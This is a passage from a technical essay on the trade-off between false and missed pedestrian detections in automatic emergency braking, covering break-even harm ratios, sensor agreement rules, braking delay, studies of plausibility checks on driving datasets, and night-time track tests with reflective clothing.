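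The harm ratio can also guide single decisions. Motro, Ghosh and Bhat (2017), in *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection*, derive the probability of collision above which a system should raise an alarm or brake:

> threshold = harm of a false alarm ÷ (harm of a false alarm + harm of a missed collision)

If a missed collision is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If it is 49,500 times as harmful, the threshold is about 0.002 per cent. This is also the proportion of real pedestrians among the detections that the example rule rejects (0.02 out of 990.02), so both methods give the same break-even point.

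Such a low threshold requires very accurate probabilities. Motro and colleagues show that if the estimated probability is never wrong by more than one percentage point, the extra expected harm is at most 1 per cent of the sum of the two harms. That limit equals the harm of 0.11 false alarms per decision when the ratio of the two harms is 10, and about 495 when the ratio is 49,500.

An automatic train's horn and emergency brake can have different thresholds, like a car's warning and braking. For the brake, *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) cites a suggested limit of one false emergency braking per 10,000 hours. At an average of 50 km/h, the car in the example would brake needlessly once every 20 hours without the rule and once every 2,000 hours with it.

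### An average can hide a group

A false rejection rate of 1 per cent does not mean that every pedestrian faces a 1 per cent risk of rejection. The rate could be 0.5 per cent for nine tenths of pedestrians and 5.5 per cent for the remaining tenth, such as children or wheelchair users:

> 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1.0%

The smaller group then faces eleven times the risk and accounts for 55 per cent of all the rejected pedestrians.

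The rule may also do more good than harm overall but more harm than good for the smaller group. Suppose that group is children, and a tenth of the ghosts are child-sized. Applied only to child-sized detections, the rule prevents 99 needless brakings and misses 0.011 children, so its break-even ratio is 9,000. For everyone else, the ratio is 99,000. In the driverless car, where a miss is 25,000 times as harmful as a needless braking, the engineers should keep the rule for adults and drop it for children. If they had used only the overall ratio of 49,500, they would have kept it for both.

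Test data with too few children would make the rule look better than it is. If only 2 per cent of the pedestrians in a test set were children, the measured average would be 0.6 per cent.

Averages can hide false positives in the same way. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a check that uses camera images to confirm obstacles found by radar. Over all 317 test cases, 66 per cent of the confirmed obstacles were real. The figure was about 77 per cent in daylight but only 27 per cent in the evening, when street lights and reflective surfaces produced extra edges in the image. Poor light led to more false confirmations, but the check still confirmed every real obstacle in the evening cases.

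### Adding checks and requiring agreement

Engineers often apply several checks in a row. Suppose there are again 1,000 ghosts and 2 pedestrians, and each of three checks removes 90 per cent of the ghosts and 1 per cent of the correct detections that reach it.

| Check | Needless brakings prevented | Pedestrians missed | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 0.0200 | 45,000 |
| Second | 90 | 0.0198 | 4,545 |
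| Third | 9 | 0.0196 | 459 |
| All three together | 999 | 0.0594 | 16,818 |

Each check rejects almost as many pedestrians as the one before, but has far fewer ghosts left to remove. In the car with an attentive driver, where the harm ratio is 2,500, the third check does more harm than good, even though the three together do much more good than harm. Engineers therefore need to calculate the effect of each added check separately, and do the same when they tighten an existing rule. If a stricter limit raises the share of ghosts removed from 99 to 99.9 per cent and the false rejection rate from 1 to 2 per cent, it prevents 9 more needless brakings and misses another 0.02 pedestrians. That is 450 brakings prevented for each additional pedestrian missed, far below the 2,500 needed.

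The table is based on the assumption that the checks make unrelated mistakes. The total loss would be 1 per cent if all three rejected the same pedestrians, and 3 per cent if no two rejected the same one. Later checks may also remove fewer ghosts than the table shows, because the ghosts that pass the first check tend to be more convincing.

With two sensors, designers can require both to detect an object or let either one trigger braking. The earlier example had a camera that detects 90 per cent of pedestrians and a lidar that detects 80 per cent, with unrelated misses. The car detects 72 per cent of pedestrians if it requires agreement and 98 per cent if either sensor is enough. Out of 2 pedestrians, it therefore misses an average of 0.56 with agreement and 0.04 without. If each sensor also produces 1,000 ghosts, ten of which appear in both, the car brakes for 10 ghosts with agreement and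 1,990 without. Requiring agreement thus prevents 1,980 needless brakings but misses 0.52 more pedestrians, so the break-even ratio is about 3,800 needless brakings per missed pedestrian. With these numbers, designers should require agreement in the car with an attentive driver but not in the driverless car.

A third sensor allows a compromise. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, discuss designs that act when at least *k* out of *n* detectors find an object. If a radar that detects 70 per cent of pedestrians joins the camera and lidar, the results are:

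| Sensors that must detect the pedestrian | Pedestrians detected |
|---|---|
| Any one | 99.4% |
| Any two | 90.2% |
| All three | 50.4% |

Requiring any two detects about as many pedestrians as the camera alone, and a ghost from a single sensor can no longer trigger braking.

### Errors that share a cause

Multiplying the sensors' error rates, as these examples do, is correct only if their errors are independent. Darkness can make them dependent by making both sensors less accurate at the same time. Suppose two camera-based detectors each miss 1 per cent of pedestrians by day and 20 per cent at night, their errors are independent within each period, and a tenth of the pedestrians appear at night. Each detector misses 2.9 per cent on average, and multiplying these averages gives a 0.08 per cent chance that both miss the same pedestrian. But at night both miss 4 per cent (20 per cent of 20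 per cent), so the true overall rate is 0.41 per cent, about five times higher.

Gottschalk and colleagues give a formula for two detectors that each fail with a small probability *p*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their failures:

> probability that both fail ≈ ρ × p + p²

If two detectors each miss 1 per cent of pedestrians and their failures are uncorrelated, both miss one pedestrian in 10,000. A correlation of only 0.01 doubles that rate. At a correlation of 0.6, both miss about 60 in 10,000.

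In the paper's experiments, pairs of neural networks classified handwritten letters and small photographs. Even when the two networks were trained on separate images, the correlation between their errors was about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. Using different network designs hardly reduced it. Training the networks to make different mistakes could bring the correlation down to zero, but made each network less accurate. In another test, each network classified three-dimensional digits seen from a different direction, as a crude stand-in for different sensors. This reduced the correlation more effectively but still didn't make the errors independent. These are simple classification tasks, and as the paper acknowledges, the results do not directly apply to cameras, lidars and radars. A more general difficulty is that proving the correlation is low enough takes roughly as much test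 data as testing the whole system directly.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, argues that camera and lidar errors are approximately independent. Fog affects both sensors, according to the paper, but in different ways. The camera may miss an object, while the lidar may detect one that isn't there because particles in the air reflect its light. This is a reasonable argument for letting either sensor trigger braking. It is weaker support for requiring both to agree, because then a miss by the camera alone would reject a pedestrian the lidar has correctly detected.

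According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a calibration fault can shift the positions that sensors report relative to each other while every sensor still appears healthy. If the camera and lidar then place the same pedestrian half a metre apart, an agreement check might reject both detections.

### The cost of waiting

At 40 mph (64 km/h), a car travels 17.9 metres in one second. If it brakes at 8 m/s², a typical figure for hard braking on a dry road, it needs 20 metres to stop. Suppose the software detects a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. If the car brakes at once, it stops just in time. After a one-second delay, which is how long Uber's test software waited in the Tempe crash, only about 2 metres remain, and the car hits the pedestrian at 38 mph.

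Shorter delays also matter. If immediate braking would only just have avoided the collision, the speed at impact is:

> impact speed = √(2 × deceleration × initial speed × delay)

| Delay | Distance travelled | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.8 m | 12 mph (19 km/h) |
| 0.2 s | 3.6 m | 17 mph (27 km/h) |
| 0.5 s | 8.9 m | 27 mph (43 km/h) |
| 1.0 s | 17.9 m | 38 mph (61 km/h) |

The first tenth of a second of delay adds the most to the impact speed, because it removes the last metres of braking, which the car would have covered slowly. If the software detects the pedestrian early enough to leave spare braking distance, the same delay may do no harm.

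Confirmation rules cause longer delays for pedestrians who are hard to detect. Suppose a rule requires detection in three consecutive frames, and detections in different frames are independent. If the detector finds a pedestrian in 90 per cent of frames, the probability that the first three frames satisfy the rule is 0.9³, or 73 per cent. At 60 per cent per frame, it is only 22 per cent. If the first three frames fail, the software keeps checking, which delays braking. At ten frames per second, the rule adds an average of 0.26 seconds at the 90 per cent detection rate, compared with braking on the first detection, and 0.74 seconds at the 60 per cent rate. A car moving at 40 mph travels 4.7 and 13.2 metres in those times. After one second, the software has still not confirmed 30 per cent of the pedestrians who are hard to detect, compared with 0.5 per cent of the others.

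Real frames are not independent, and *The missing link* (2021) points out that the relation between errors in single frames and errors over several frames can change with the conditions. Engineers therefore can't calculate the delay in rain from a per-frame detection rate and a formula they checked only in dry weather.

Some tests leave little time to confirm a detection. In simulation data that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, submitted to NHTSA, a car had to respond within 0.35 seconds to avoid a partly hidden pedestrian in one of the tests for the new AEB rule. Waiting for three frames at ten frames per second would take at least 0.2 seconds of that.

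*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) measured the effect of a similar delay in simulated motorway driving. When the vehicle ahead went undetected for more than 0.4 seconds, the controller treated it as a new object once it reappeared. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3 per cent of runs ended in a collision.

### Do false positives cost lives too?

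Plausibility checks have a stronger justification if needless braking also injures people. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) of Mobileye write that suppliers tune AEB for an extremely low rate of false positives, partly because needless braking can cause rear-end collisions. They acknowledge that this tuning makes the systems miss more vehicles. They propose braking earlier and more gently, which makes each false positive less dangerous and lets designers use less strict rules. Mobileye sells such systems, so it has an interest in the proposal, but the reasoning follows from the break-even formula. If needless braking does a tenth of the harm, the harm ratio is ten times higher, and a rule is worth having only if it rejects far fewer pedestrians.

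Some evidence supports the rear-end risk. Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, compared police-reported crash rates for cars with and without these systems in 22 US states between 2010 and 2014. Cars with both a warning and AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 50 per cent less often, but other vehicles hit them from behind 20 per cent more often. If the two kinds of crash were equally common without the systems, the total still fell by 15 per cent. Low-speed AEB, which worked up to 19 mph, reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 43 per cent and crashes from behind by 12 per cent. The study does not separate needless braking from justified braking, and a car that stops hard for a real obstacle can also be hit from behind. It therefore can't show how many of the extra crashes, if any, were caused by braking for objects that weren't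 there.

The Alliance, Toyota and Volkswagen argued that requiring cars to avoid all contact in NHTSA's tests would lead to more false positives and more rear-end crashes. NHTSA replied that they had no data showing an increase in false positives. It had no such data either, and assumed that the rate would stay the same as in current cars. Because it estimated the rule's benefits at 17 to 21 times its costs, it thought extra rear-end crashes were unlikely to make the costs exceed the benefits. The dispute may continue. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, by the law firm Nelson Mullins, reports that the US Department of Transportation told a court in March 2026 that it was preparing a proposal to give manufacturers two more years to comply.

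False positives can also lead drivers to switch AEB off. In the original example, the rule rejects 1 per cent of correct detections. If needless braking would otherwise make more than about 1 per cent of drivers switch AEB off, the rule saves more pedestrians than it loses, even if the braking itself harms no one. This seems plausible for the first check, which reduces needless brakings from 15 a year to about one every seven years for a person who drives 15,000 kilometres a year. But it is a poor argument for adding a second check, since few drivers would switch off a system that brakes needlessly once in seven years. Drivers will also have less opportunity to switch AEB off in cars that comply with NHTSA's regulation, which bans controls whose only purpose is to turn it off.

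### A low false alarm rate may not be enough

*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tests a last-resort braking system that waits for several consecutive sensor scans before it brakes. In trials with crossing traffic and pedestrians, the system braked needlessly in 1.12 per cent of the cases without a collision and failed to brake in 8,387 of 34,663 avoidable collisions (24 per cent). The trials included about two harmless cases for every avoidable collision. If a road had 10,000 harmless crossings for every one that would end in a collision, the system would brake needlessly 112 times for each potential collision.

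*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculated whether acting on alarms was worthwhile for simulated robot arms. A monitor watched each attempt at a task and, if it predicted failure, stopped the arm and started again. One monitor caught 88 per cent of failures but also stopped 7.25 per cent of the attempts that would have succeeded. Because it usually raised the alarm late, each correct alarm saved little time, and each false alarm wasted about 14 times as much as a correct one saved. The break-even false alarm rate was only 1.01 per cent, so the robot would have done better without the monitor. Even for a monitor that recognised every failure immediately, the break-even rate would have been only 2.0 to 3.3 per cent. Another monitor, with a false alarm rate of 2.3 per cent, still appeared to waste slightly more time than it saved.

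The same calculation applies to cars, but these percentages do not, because missing a pedestrian is far worse than letting a robot arm waste time on a failed attempt. The calculation accounts for how common failures are and how much loss an alarm can still prevent when it arrives. A car whose checks delay braking until the last two metres may have very few false alarms and still prevent almost none of the harm.

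## Experiments on recorded driving data

Researchers can use recorded driving data to measure a plausibility check's false rejection rate, which is the share of correct detections it removes. They take images or lidar scans in which people have labelled the pedestrians and vehicles, run a detector on them, apply the check and compare the detections it removes with the labels. Several of the papers below don't report this rate. They give only the number of false positives the check found, or how often its alarms were right.

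KITTI, nuScenes and Argoverse contain recordings made from cars. MS-COCO and Pascal VOC contain general photographs, so results from them apply less directly to driving. A detection normally counts as correct if its box overlaps a labelled object closely enough. The usual measure, intersection over union, divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and a common minimum is 0.5. A box that covers only the top 40 per cent of a labelled pedestrian scores 0.4, so it counts as a false positive even though the pedestrian is there.

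### Looking for body parts

*Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct counts for people. One network finds whole people, and a second finds heads, torsos, hands and five other body parts. If no detected body part sufficiently overlaps the box around a detected person, the check treats that box as a false detection. For comparison, the researchers replaced the body-part detector with a second detector of whole people. They also trained one network to find both people and body parts. They tested each arrangement with three types of detector on 11,691 MS-COCO photographs, all containing people.

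| Detector | What the check compares with | Images with a false positive | Alarms in those images | Alarms in other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Second person detector | 1,478 | 545 | 751 |
| FCOS | Separate body-part detector | 1,478 | 304 | 117 |
| FCOS | Parts found by the same network | 943 | 54 | 49 |
| YOLOX | Second person detector | 799 | 151 | 278 |
| YOLOX | Separate body-part detector | 799 | 139 | 100 |
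| YOLOX | Parts found by the same network | 432 | 9 | 18 |
| Cascade R-CNN | Second person detector | 1,113 | 328 | 455 |
| Cascade R-CNN | Separate body-part detector | 1,113 | 104 | 83 |
| Cascade R-CNN | Parts found by the same network | 639 | 12 | 28 |

The images in the last column contain no false positives, so each alarm means that the check would have discarded at least one correctly detected person. This happened in 117 of 10,213 images (1.1 per cent) with FCOS and separate body parts, and in 7.4 per cent with a second person detector. The share of people rejected is probably lower, because many images show several people.

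Schwaiger and colleagues also counted individual detections and subtracted the number of correct ones discarded from the number of false ones caught. With a second person detector, the result was negative every time, meaning the check discarded more correct detections than false ones. With separate body parts, the result was slightly above zero, except for YOLOX on Pascal VOC, and with the single network it was about zero.

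A result near zero means the check discards about as many real people as ghosts. At that ratio, the check would be worth using only if missing a person did no more harm than reacting to a ghost. But the ratio depends on the mix of images. Every test photograph contains a person, whereas a car can drive for hours with nobody in its path.

These rates can be applied to a more realistic mix, such as the earlier example of 1,000 ghosts and 2 pedestrians per million kilometres. With FCOS, the body-part check raised an alarm in 21 per cent of the images that contained a false positive. If it also removed 21 per cent of the ghosts on the road and rejected 1.1 per cent of the pedestrians, its break-even ratio would be about 9,000. It would do more good than harm in the car with an attentive driver, where a miss was 2,500 times as harmful as needless braking, but not in the driverless car, where a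 miss was 25,000 times as harmful. The second person detector would have a ratio of about 2,500, making it borderline even with a driver. This calculation is rough because it treats each image as a single detection and assumes that rates measured on photographs also hold in traffic.

When a detector improves, a larger share of a check's alarms can be wrong. In the table, YOLOX produced false positives in about half as many images as FCOS, and the share of body-part alarms that were correct fell from 72 per cent with FCOS to 58 per cent with YOLOX. On Pascal VOC, the same check on YOLOX gave 28 correct alarms and 41 wrong ones. Most of the detectors in this section are several years old, so a current one would probably produce fewer false positives for a check to find.

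Training the FCOS network to find body parts as well as people reduced the number of images with a false positive by 535, from 1,478 to 943. The separate body-part check had raised alarms in only 304 of the images with a false positive. The number of images with a missed person hardly changed (3,885 before training, 3,834 after), so the reduction in false positives did not come from missing more people. The other two detectors show the same pattern, although with Cascade R-CNN the number of images with a missed person rose slightly, from 3,903 to 3,975.

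In *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception*, Keser (2023) points out that a check starting from the detector's boxes cannot find people the detector missed. A body-part detector can, because it searches the whole image. With FCOS, it raised a correct alarm in 1,698 of the 3,885 images with a missed person and a false alarm in 495 other images. It was therefore much better at finding missed people than at finding ghost detections.

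### A second network for each box

*Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) describes a different design, which examines only the part of the image inside each box. A filter first removes most of the effects of colour and lighting. A small network then checks for a head, arm, torso, leg or hand and uses these to classify the object as a person or not. If its result differs from the detector's, the check raises an alarm.

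The researchers tested the check on pedestrian boxes that a detector called SqueezeDet produced for KITTI images. Without adaptation, the check found only 1 per cent of the false pedestrian boxes, though 83 per cent of its alarms were right. After further training on examples of SqueezeDet's correct and false boxes, it found 95 per cent of the false boxes, and 72 per cent of its alarms were right. For cars, the adapted check found 56 per cent of the false boxes, and 81 per cent of its alarms were right.

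The paper does not report the false rejection rate, and these figures are not enough to work it out. For every 100 false pedestrian boxes, the adapted check catches 95 and also flags about 37 correct boxes. Those 37 are 3.7 per cent of the correct boxes if SqueezeDet produces ten correct boxes for each false one, but 18 per cent if it produces only two. The paper summarises its result as "less than 30% false alarms". This is the share of alarms that are wrong, but a reader could easily mistake it for the share of correct pedestrian boxes rejected.

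Even when a check correctly flags a false positive, deleting the box can leave the car with no detection of a real pedestrian. False positives in this test include badly placed boxes on real people, and such a box may be the only one for that person. Keser and colleagues found these boxes hard to judge. KITTI's labels cover only the visible part of an object, so a box containing half a person may be a correct detection of someone half hidden or a misplaced detection of someone in full view. The image inside the box looks the same in both cases.

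On MS-COCO, with the YOLOv5 detector and no adaptation, the check found only 4 per cent of the false person boxes. Only 31 per cent of its alarms were right, so it flagged about nine correct detections for every four false ones.

Bad weather may make such a check stricter than its designers intended. In a separate test on labelled pictures, the small network classified people with 87 per cent accuracy in clean images but 65 per cent after the researchers added artificial snow. They did not measure how many correct detections the check would reject in snow, but it would presumably reject more when the network recognises people less often.

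### Motion in the image

As a car drives towards a pedestrian, the pedestrian's image grows and shifts fairly steadily. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2024) uses this to score how credible a detection is. The method estimates how far each pixel has moved since the previous frame, known as optical flow, and takes the median sideways movement inside the box around the pedestrian. It fits a straight line to these medians from recent frames and measures how far they depart from it. It then compares this irregularity with the change in the box's size to produce a score between 0 and 1. A sudden jump in the movement gives a low score.

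The researchers tested the plausibility check on 142 pedestrian tracks from Argoverse, using the RetinaNet detector. They mainly wanted to find moments when the detector lost a pedestrian, but they also measured how many correct detections received a low score. For pedestrians the car would reach within two seconds, a threshold of 0.1 wrongly marked at most 1 per cent of correct detections as not credible, and a threshold of 0.3 wrongly marked at most 2 per cent. But the 0.3 threshold also recognised more of the missed pedestrians, at least 94 per cent compared with 88 per cent for 0.1.

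These rates are low and come from real driving. But the experiment compared correct detections with missed pedestrians, not ghosts, so it doesn't measure how many ghosts the score would remove. The low rates also apply only at close range (two seconds at 50 km/h is 28 metres). The score separated the two groups less clearly when the car would have taken longer to reach the pedestrian.

Lyssenko and colleagues looked at 35 images in which a correct detection had scored below 0.3. In 12 the pedestrian was far away and hardly moved in the image, in 9 something partly hid the pedestrian, and in 14 the box was inaccurate. They chose the images for variety, so the counts do not show how common each cause is, but the examples do indicate which pedestrians such a check would tend to reject. For instance, someone who briefly disappears behind a parked van causes the kind of sudden change in movement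 that lowers the score.

### Lidar shadows and reflections

A solid object blocks a lidar's beams, so the space behind it, its shadow, should contain no lidar points. *Shadow-Catcher* (2020), a security paper, uses this to detect objects faked in the lidar data. The check estimates where each detected object's shadow should fall and searches that area for points. Points near the middle of the shadow or close to the object count more than points near the shadow's edges, because the estimated edges are imprecise. The search covers only the lowest 20 centimetres above the ground, which keeps tree branches and road signs from filling the shadow with points.

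On KITTI scans, the check still flagged 6.9 per cent of genuine objects, usually because points from a larger object behind them fell inside the expected shadow. According to the paper, this matters less for safety because the check would correctly accept the larger object. That is reasonable if both objects are about equally far away. But if a pedestrian is standing five metres in front of a lorry, a car that brakes only for the lorry may hit the pedestrian before it stops.

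A rate of 6.9 per cent is too high to justify deleting detections in the driverless car from the earlier example. Even if the check removed all 1,000 ghosts, it would also reject, on average, 0.14 of the 2 pedestrians. The break-even ratio would then be about 7,200, but the example requires 25,000. *Shadow-Catcher* adds a second step that looks for dense clusters of points in a suspicious shadow. Of 2,202 genuine shadows, 86 per cent contained no such cluster, so this step could restore some of the objects flagged by the first.

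A more recent approach removes false lidar points before they reach the detector. *Ghost-FWL* (Ikeda, Hara and colleagues, 2026) deals with reflections from glass, which can make a person or wall appear where there is none. An ordinary lidar reports only the distance of the strongest returns. The lidar in this study records the strength of the whole returning signal over time, and a neural network uses this to classify each peak as object, glass, ghost or noise. The researchers labelled 24,412 frames, recorded from a mobile platform in ten indoor and outdoor scenes, such as glass-fronted buildings and shop windows.

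Removing the points classified as ghosts cut the false positives they caused in object detection about fiftyfold. This was a much larger reduction than any of the image checks achieved, but it covers only one cause of ghosts, in places chosen for their glass. It also does not measure how often the method classifies points from a real person as a reflection, which its safety for pedestrians depends on.

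The labelling method could affect the results. The researchers built a map of each scene and labelled a peak as a ghost if it did not match the map and either lay beyond a glass surface or came from a signal that had bounced off one. A person walking behind a glass door could have been labelled a ghost, because the map does not include moving people. Experts reviewed the labels and may have corrected such cases.

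### Checks on cars

The energy-based checker of Vivekanandan and colleagues tests boxes against the shape of a car and the level of the road. In one published comparison on KITTI, using the camera-based detector MonoRUn, average precision was much higher with the checker than without it. Average precision combines how many cars a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. The paper gives no count of the real cars that the checker rejected.

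The paper claims far fewer missed cars than with the original detector. Deleting boxes alone can't reduce the number of missed cars, so something else must have contributed. The method adjusts boxes while checking them, which may have turned some badly placed ones into matches. It also considers only nearby cars, which are easier to detect. Without separate counts, the improvement in precision does not show how many real cars the checker lost.

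Fang and colleagues give even less information. In their geometric filter, which they also tested on KITTI cars, the height rule caught the 1 per cent of boxes mentioned earlier. Rules about size and depth removed "almost 5%" of more complicated cases, but it is unclear whether that is a share of all detections or only of the wrong ones. The only evidence that the filter removed the right boxes is a set of example pictures, so the results would not show it if, say, one in ten of the removed boxes had been a real car.

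In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020), Kang, Raghavan and colleagues inspected 50 random samples flagged by each of their rules. They tested three of the rules on vehicles in a street video. Of the samples flagged because an object vanished for a moment and returned, 96 per cent were errors. The figure was 88 per cent for objects that appeared only briefly and 100 per cent for groups of three heavily overlapping boxes. A fourth rule flagged vehicles in nuScenes that the lidar detector found and the camera detector did not. In 98 per cent of those samples, at least one of the detectors was wrong.

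These figures are impressive for rules that take fewer than 60 lines of code, but they would not justify deleting what the rules flag. When a car vanishes for one frame, the error is a missing box, which should be corrected by adding one. When the lidar finds a vehicle that the camera has missed, deleting the lidar's box removes a correct detection. Kang and colleagues used the lidar boxes to fill in missing camera boxes and retrained the camera detector on the result, which raised its average precision from 10.6 to 14.1 without new human labels.

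The brief-appearance rule would be the most dangerous to apply to pedestrians. Six of its 50 samples were not errors, and a child glimpsed between parked cars also appears only briefly. Fifty samples are also too few to rule out rare mistakes, because even if all 50 samples for a rule are right, the true share of wrong alarms could be as high as about 6 per cent.

### Small, hidden and rare pedestrians

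Lyssenko and colleagues report results by time to collision, which is the closest any of the studies comes to a breakdown by distance. Schwaiger and colleagues average their results over everyone in the data, as do Keser and colleagues. Neither group separates adults from children, or people in full view from people partly hidden.

The test data also leave out many of the people for whom a check is most likely to fail. Schwaiger and colleagues excluded people whose boxes were smaller than 2,247 pixels. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and boxes half as wide as they are tall, an adult of 1.7 metres falls below that size beyond about 25 metres, and a child of 0.95 metres beyond about 14 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs 12 metres to stop even under hard braking, so a road test with the same size limit would exclude the child until the car had only about 2 metres left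 in which to start braking.

KITTI divides its objects into easy, moderate and hard levels according to the height of the box, how much of the object is hidden and how much lies outside the image. The results for the energy-based checker and for the small network that examines each box come from the easy level. Detectors do worse on the other two levels. In tests by Fang and colleagues, the average precision of their image detector for pedestrians and cyclists fell from 84 per cent on the easy level to 65 per cent on the hard one. A check that relies on a second detector is likely to do worse on harder objects too.

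Rare groups need far more data than these experiments contain. If a check rejects none of *n* independently chosen pedestrians, the true false rejection rate could still, with 95 per cent confidence, be as high as:

> upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show that the rejection rate is below 1 per cent, researchers need about 300 pedestrians without a single rejection, and to show that it is below 0.1 per cent, they need 3,000. They need the same numbers of children to show this for children. If 2 per cent of the pedestrians in the 142 Argoverse tracks were children, there would be about three. Recording each of them for longer would barely help, because frames of the same child in the same street are not independent tests.

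### Missing labels

Labels contain mistakes, and these tend to make a check look better than it is. To find out why their check had overlooked so many "hallucinated" objects in MS-COCO, Keser and colleagues examined more than 50 of them by hand. Most resulted from missing, inaccurate or inconsistent labels. In many crowded photographs, for example, the labelers had not drawn a box around everyone.

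When the check rejects a person who is missing from the labels, the test counts this as a ghost removed. Suppose a check removes 100 boxes, and according to the labels 90 were ghosts and 10 were people. If 10 of those 90 were unlabelled people, the check rejected 20 people, twice the measured number. This matters most for people who are small or partly hidden, because human labellers are more likely to overlook them too.

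Labellers can also label the same object differently. If a tree trunk stands in front of a car, some draw one box around the whole car and others draw a box on each side of the trunk. A detector that draws one box, and a plausibility check that accepts it, would be counted as correct under the first policy but wrong under the second.

Splitting the data at random can also make an adapted check look better than it is. Keser and colleagues split KITTI at random into equal halves for training and testing. Images taken moments apart can then end up in different halves, so the researchers may have tested the check on some of the same people and streets it was trained on.

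### From frames to crashes

Most of these experiments count detections in single frames, but a car responds to a pedestrian over many frames. Suppose a dataset shows 100 pedestrians in 20 frames each, at ten frames per second, and a check rejects 40 of the 2,000 correct detections. The false rejection rate is 2 per cent however those rejections are distributed. If they are spread over 40 people, each person's detection is missing for a tenth of a second, and a tracker will usually bridge the gap. If they all belong to two people, the car fails to respond to either of them for two seconds.

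The second pattern is more likely than it would be by chance, because a short or half-hidden person usually stays that way from one frame to the next. A paper could show how often it happens by reporting each pedestrian's longest run of consecutive rejections alongside the overall rejection rate.

Kang and colleagues could not use their rule about vanishing objects on nuScenes because its labelled frames are half a second apart. A car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in that time. Data this sparse also cannot show whether a check delayed braking by two or three tenths of a second.

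A recording also stays the same whatever the software decides. If a check rejects a pedestrian in a KITTI image, the human driver in the recording still slows down or steers around the person, so the next frames show a less dangerous situation than the software would have created. Researchers can use the dataset to show that the check discarded a correct detection, but not to determine whether the car would have braked in time once the software detected the person again.

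## Track tests with pedestrian dummies and harmless objects

A track test covers the whole chain from sensor to brake, so unlike recorded data, it can show whether a car stops in time. Testers drive the car towards a dummy that crosses its path and measure how much the car slows before reaching it. They usually have no access to the software's logs, so they cannot tell whether the software detected the dummy and rejected the detection or never detected it.

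### Reflective clothing at night

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three 2023 cars for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. The Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester all detect pedestrians with cameras, and two of them also have radar. Each car approached a crosswalk in the dark at 40 km/h (25 mph) while an adult dummy crossed from the near or the far side.

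The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective running jacket over black clothes, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Roadworkers' clothing has similar strips, though usually on bright orange or yellow cloth. The researchers set the crosswalk lighting to 0, 10 or 20 lux. The US highway authority recommends 20 lux.

The Honda hit the dummy in 84 per cent of 55 runs and the Mazda in 88 per cent of 59. The Subaru hit it once in 53 runs, when the dummy wore strips under 10 lux, after slowing by 82 per cent. The table gives the other two cars' average speed reductions with low beams, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

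| Car and crosswalk lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from only about four runs, because the researchers made at most three per condition and stopped after two if the result was clear. The Honda's drop from 95 to 62 per cent under brighter light could therefore be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the zeros for the strips, because neither car slowed in any of those runs, whatever the lighting and whichever side the dummy came from.

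AAA, the US motoring association, also found mixed results in night tests in 2025. The cars avoided 60 per cent of impacts, up from none in 2019, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. When AAA dressed the dummy in the high-visibility clothing of roadside assistance crews, the results ranged from better avoidance to no detection at all.

In October 2026, the German motoring club ADAC published a test of six cars (*ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten*, 2026). The cars were a Dacia Duster, an Opel Astra, a Hyundai Tucson, a BYD Seal, a Tesla Model Y and a Mercedes CLA. According to the Lithuanian news site tv3.lt, ADAC first found the highest speed at which each car could avoid a dummy in ordinary clothes, then repeated the run at that speed with the dummy in different clothes.

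All six cars stopped for an adult in a simple reflective vest. When the adult wore full reflective workwear, the kind builders and rescue crews wear, almost all of them braked too late or not at all. All six also recognised a child in dark clothes, but only the Mercedes avoided a child in reflective clothing with a school bag who ran out from behind a parked car. Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht* reports that the Mercedes warned late or braked only partly for the adult in workwear.

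ADAC's choice of speed makes the test very sensitive to delay, because a car at the highest speed from which it can stop in time has no braking distance to spare. At 50 km/h and a deceleration of 8 m/s², braking 0.2 seconds late would make a car that could have just stopped in time collide at 24 km/h. Some of the failures may therefore come from a delay of only two or three frames, while a car that never brakes has a more serious problem. ADAC warns against ranking the six cars by their results because the test speeds differed from car to car.

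### What went wrong inside the cars

None of these tests shows whether the sensor, the detector or a plausibility check failed. The strips may have reflected so much light from the headlights that the camera image was overexposed. The neural network may have failed to recognize a person in a usable image because it had learned from pictures of people without such strips. Or the network may have detected a person, but a plausibility check then discarded the detection, perhaps because the bounding box had the wrong shape or changed too much from frame to frame.

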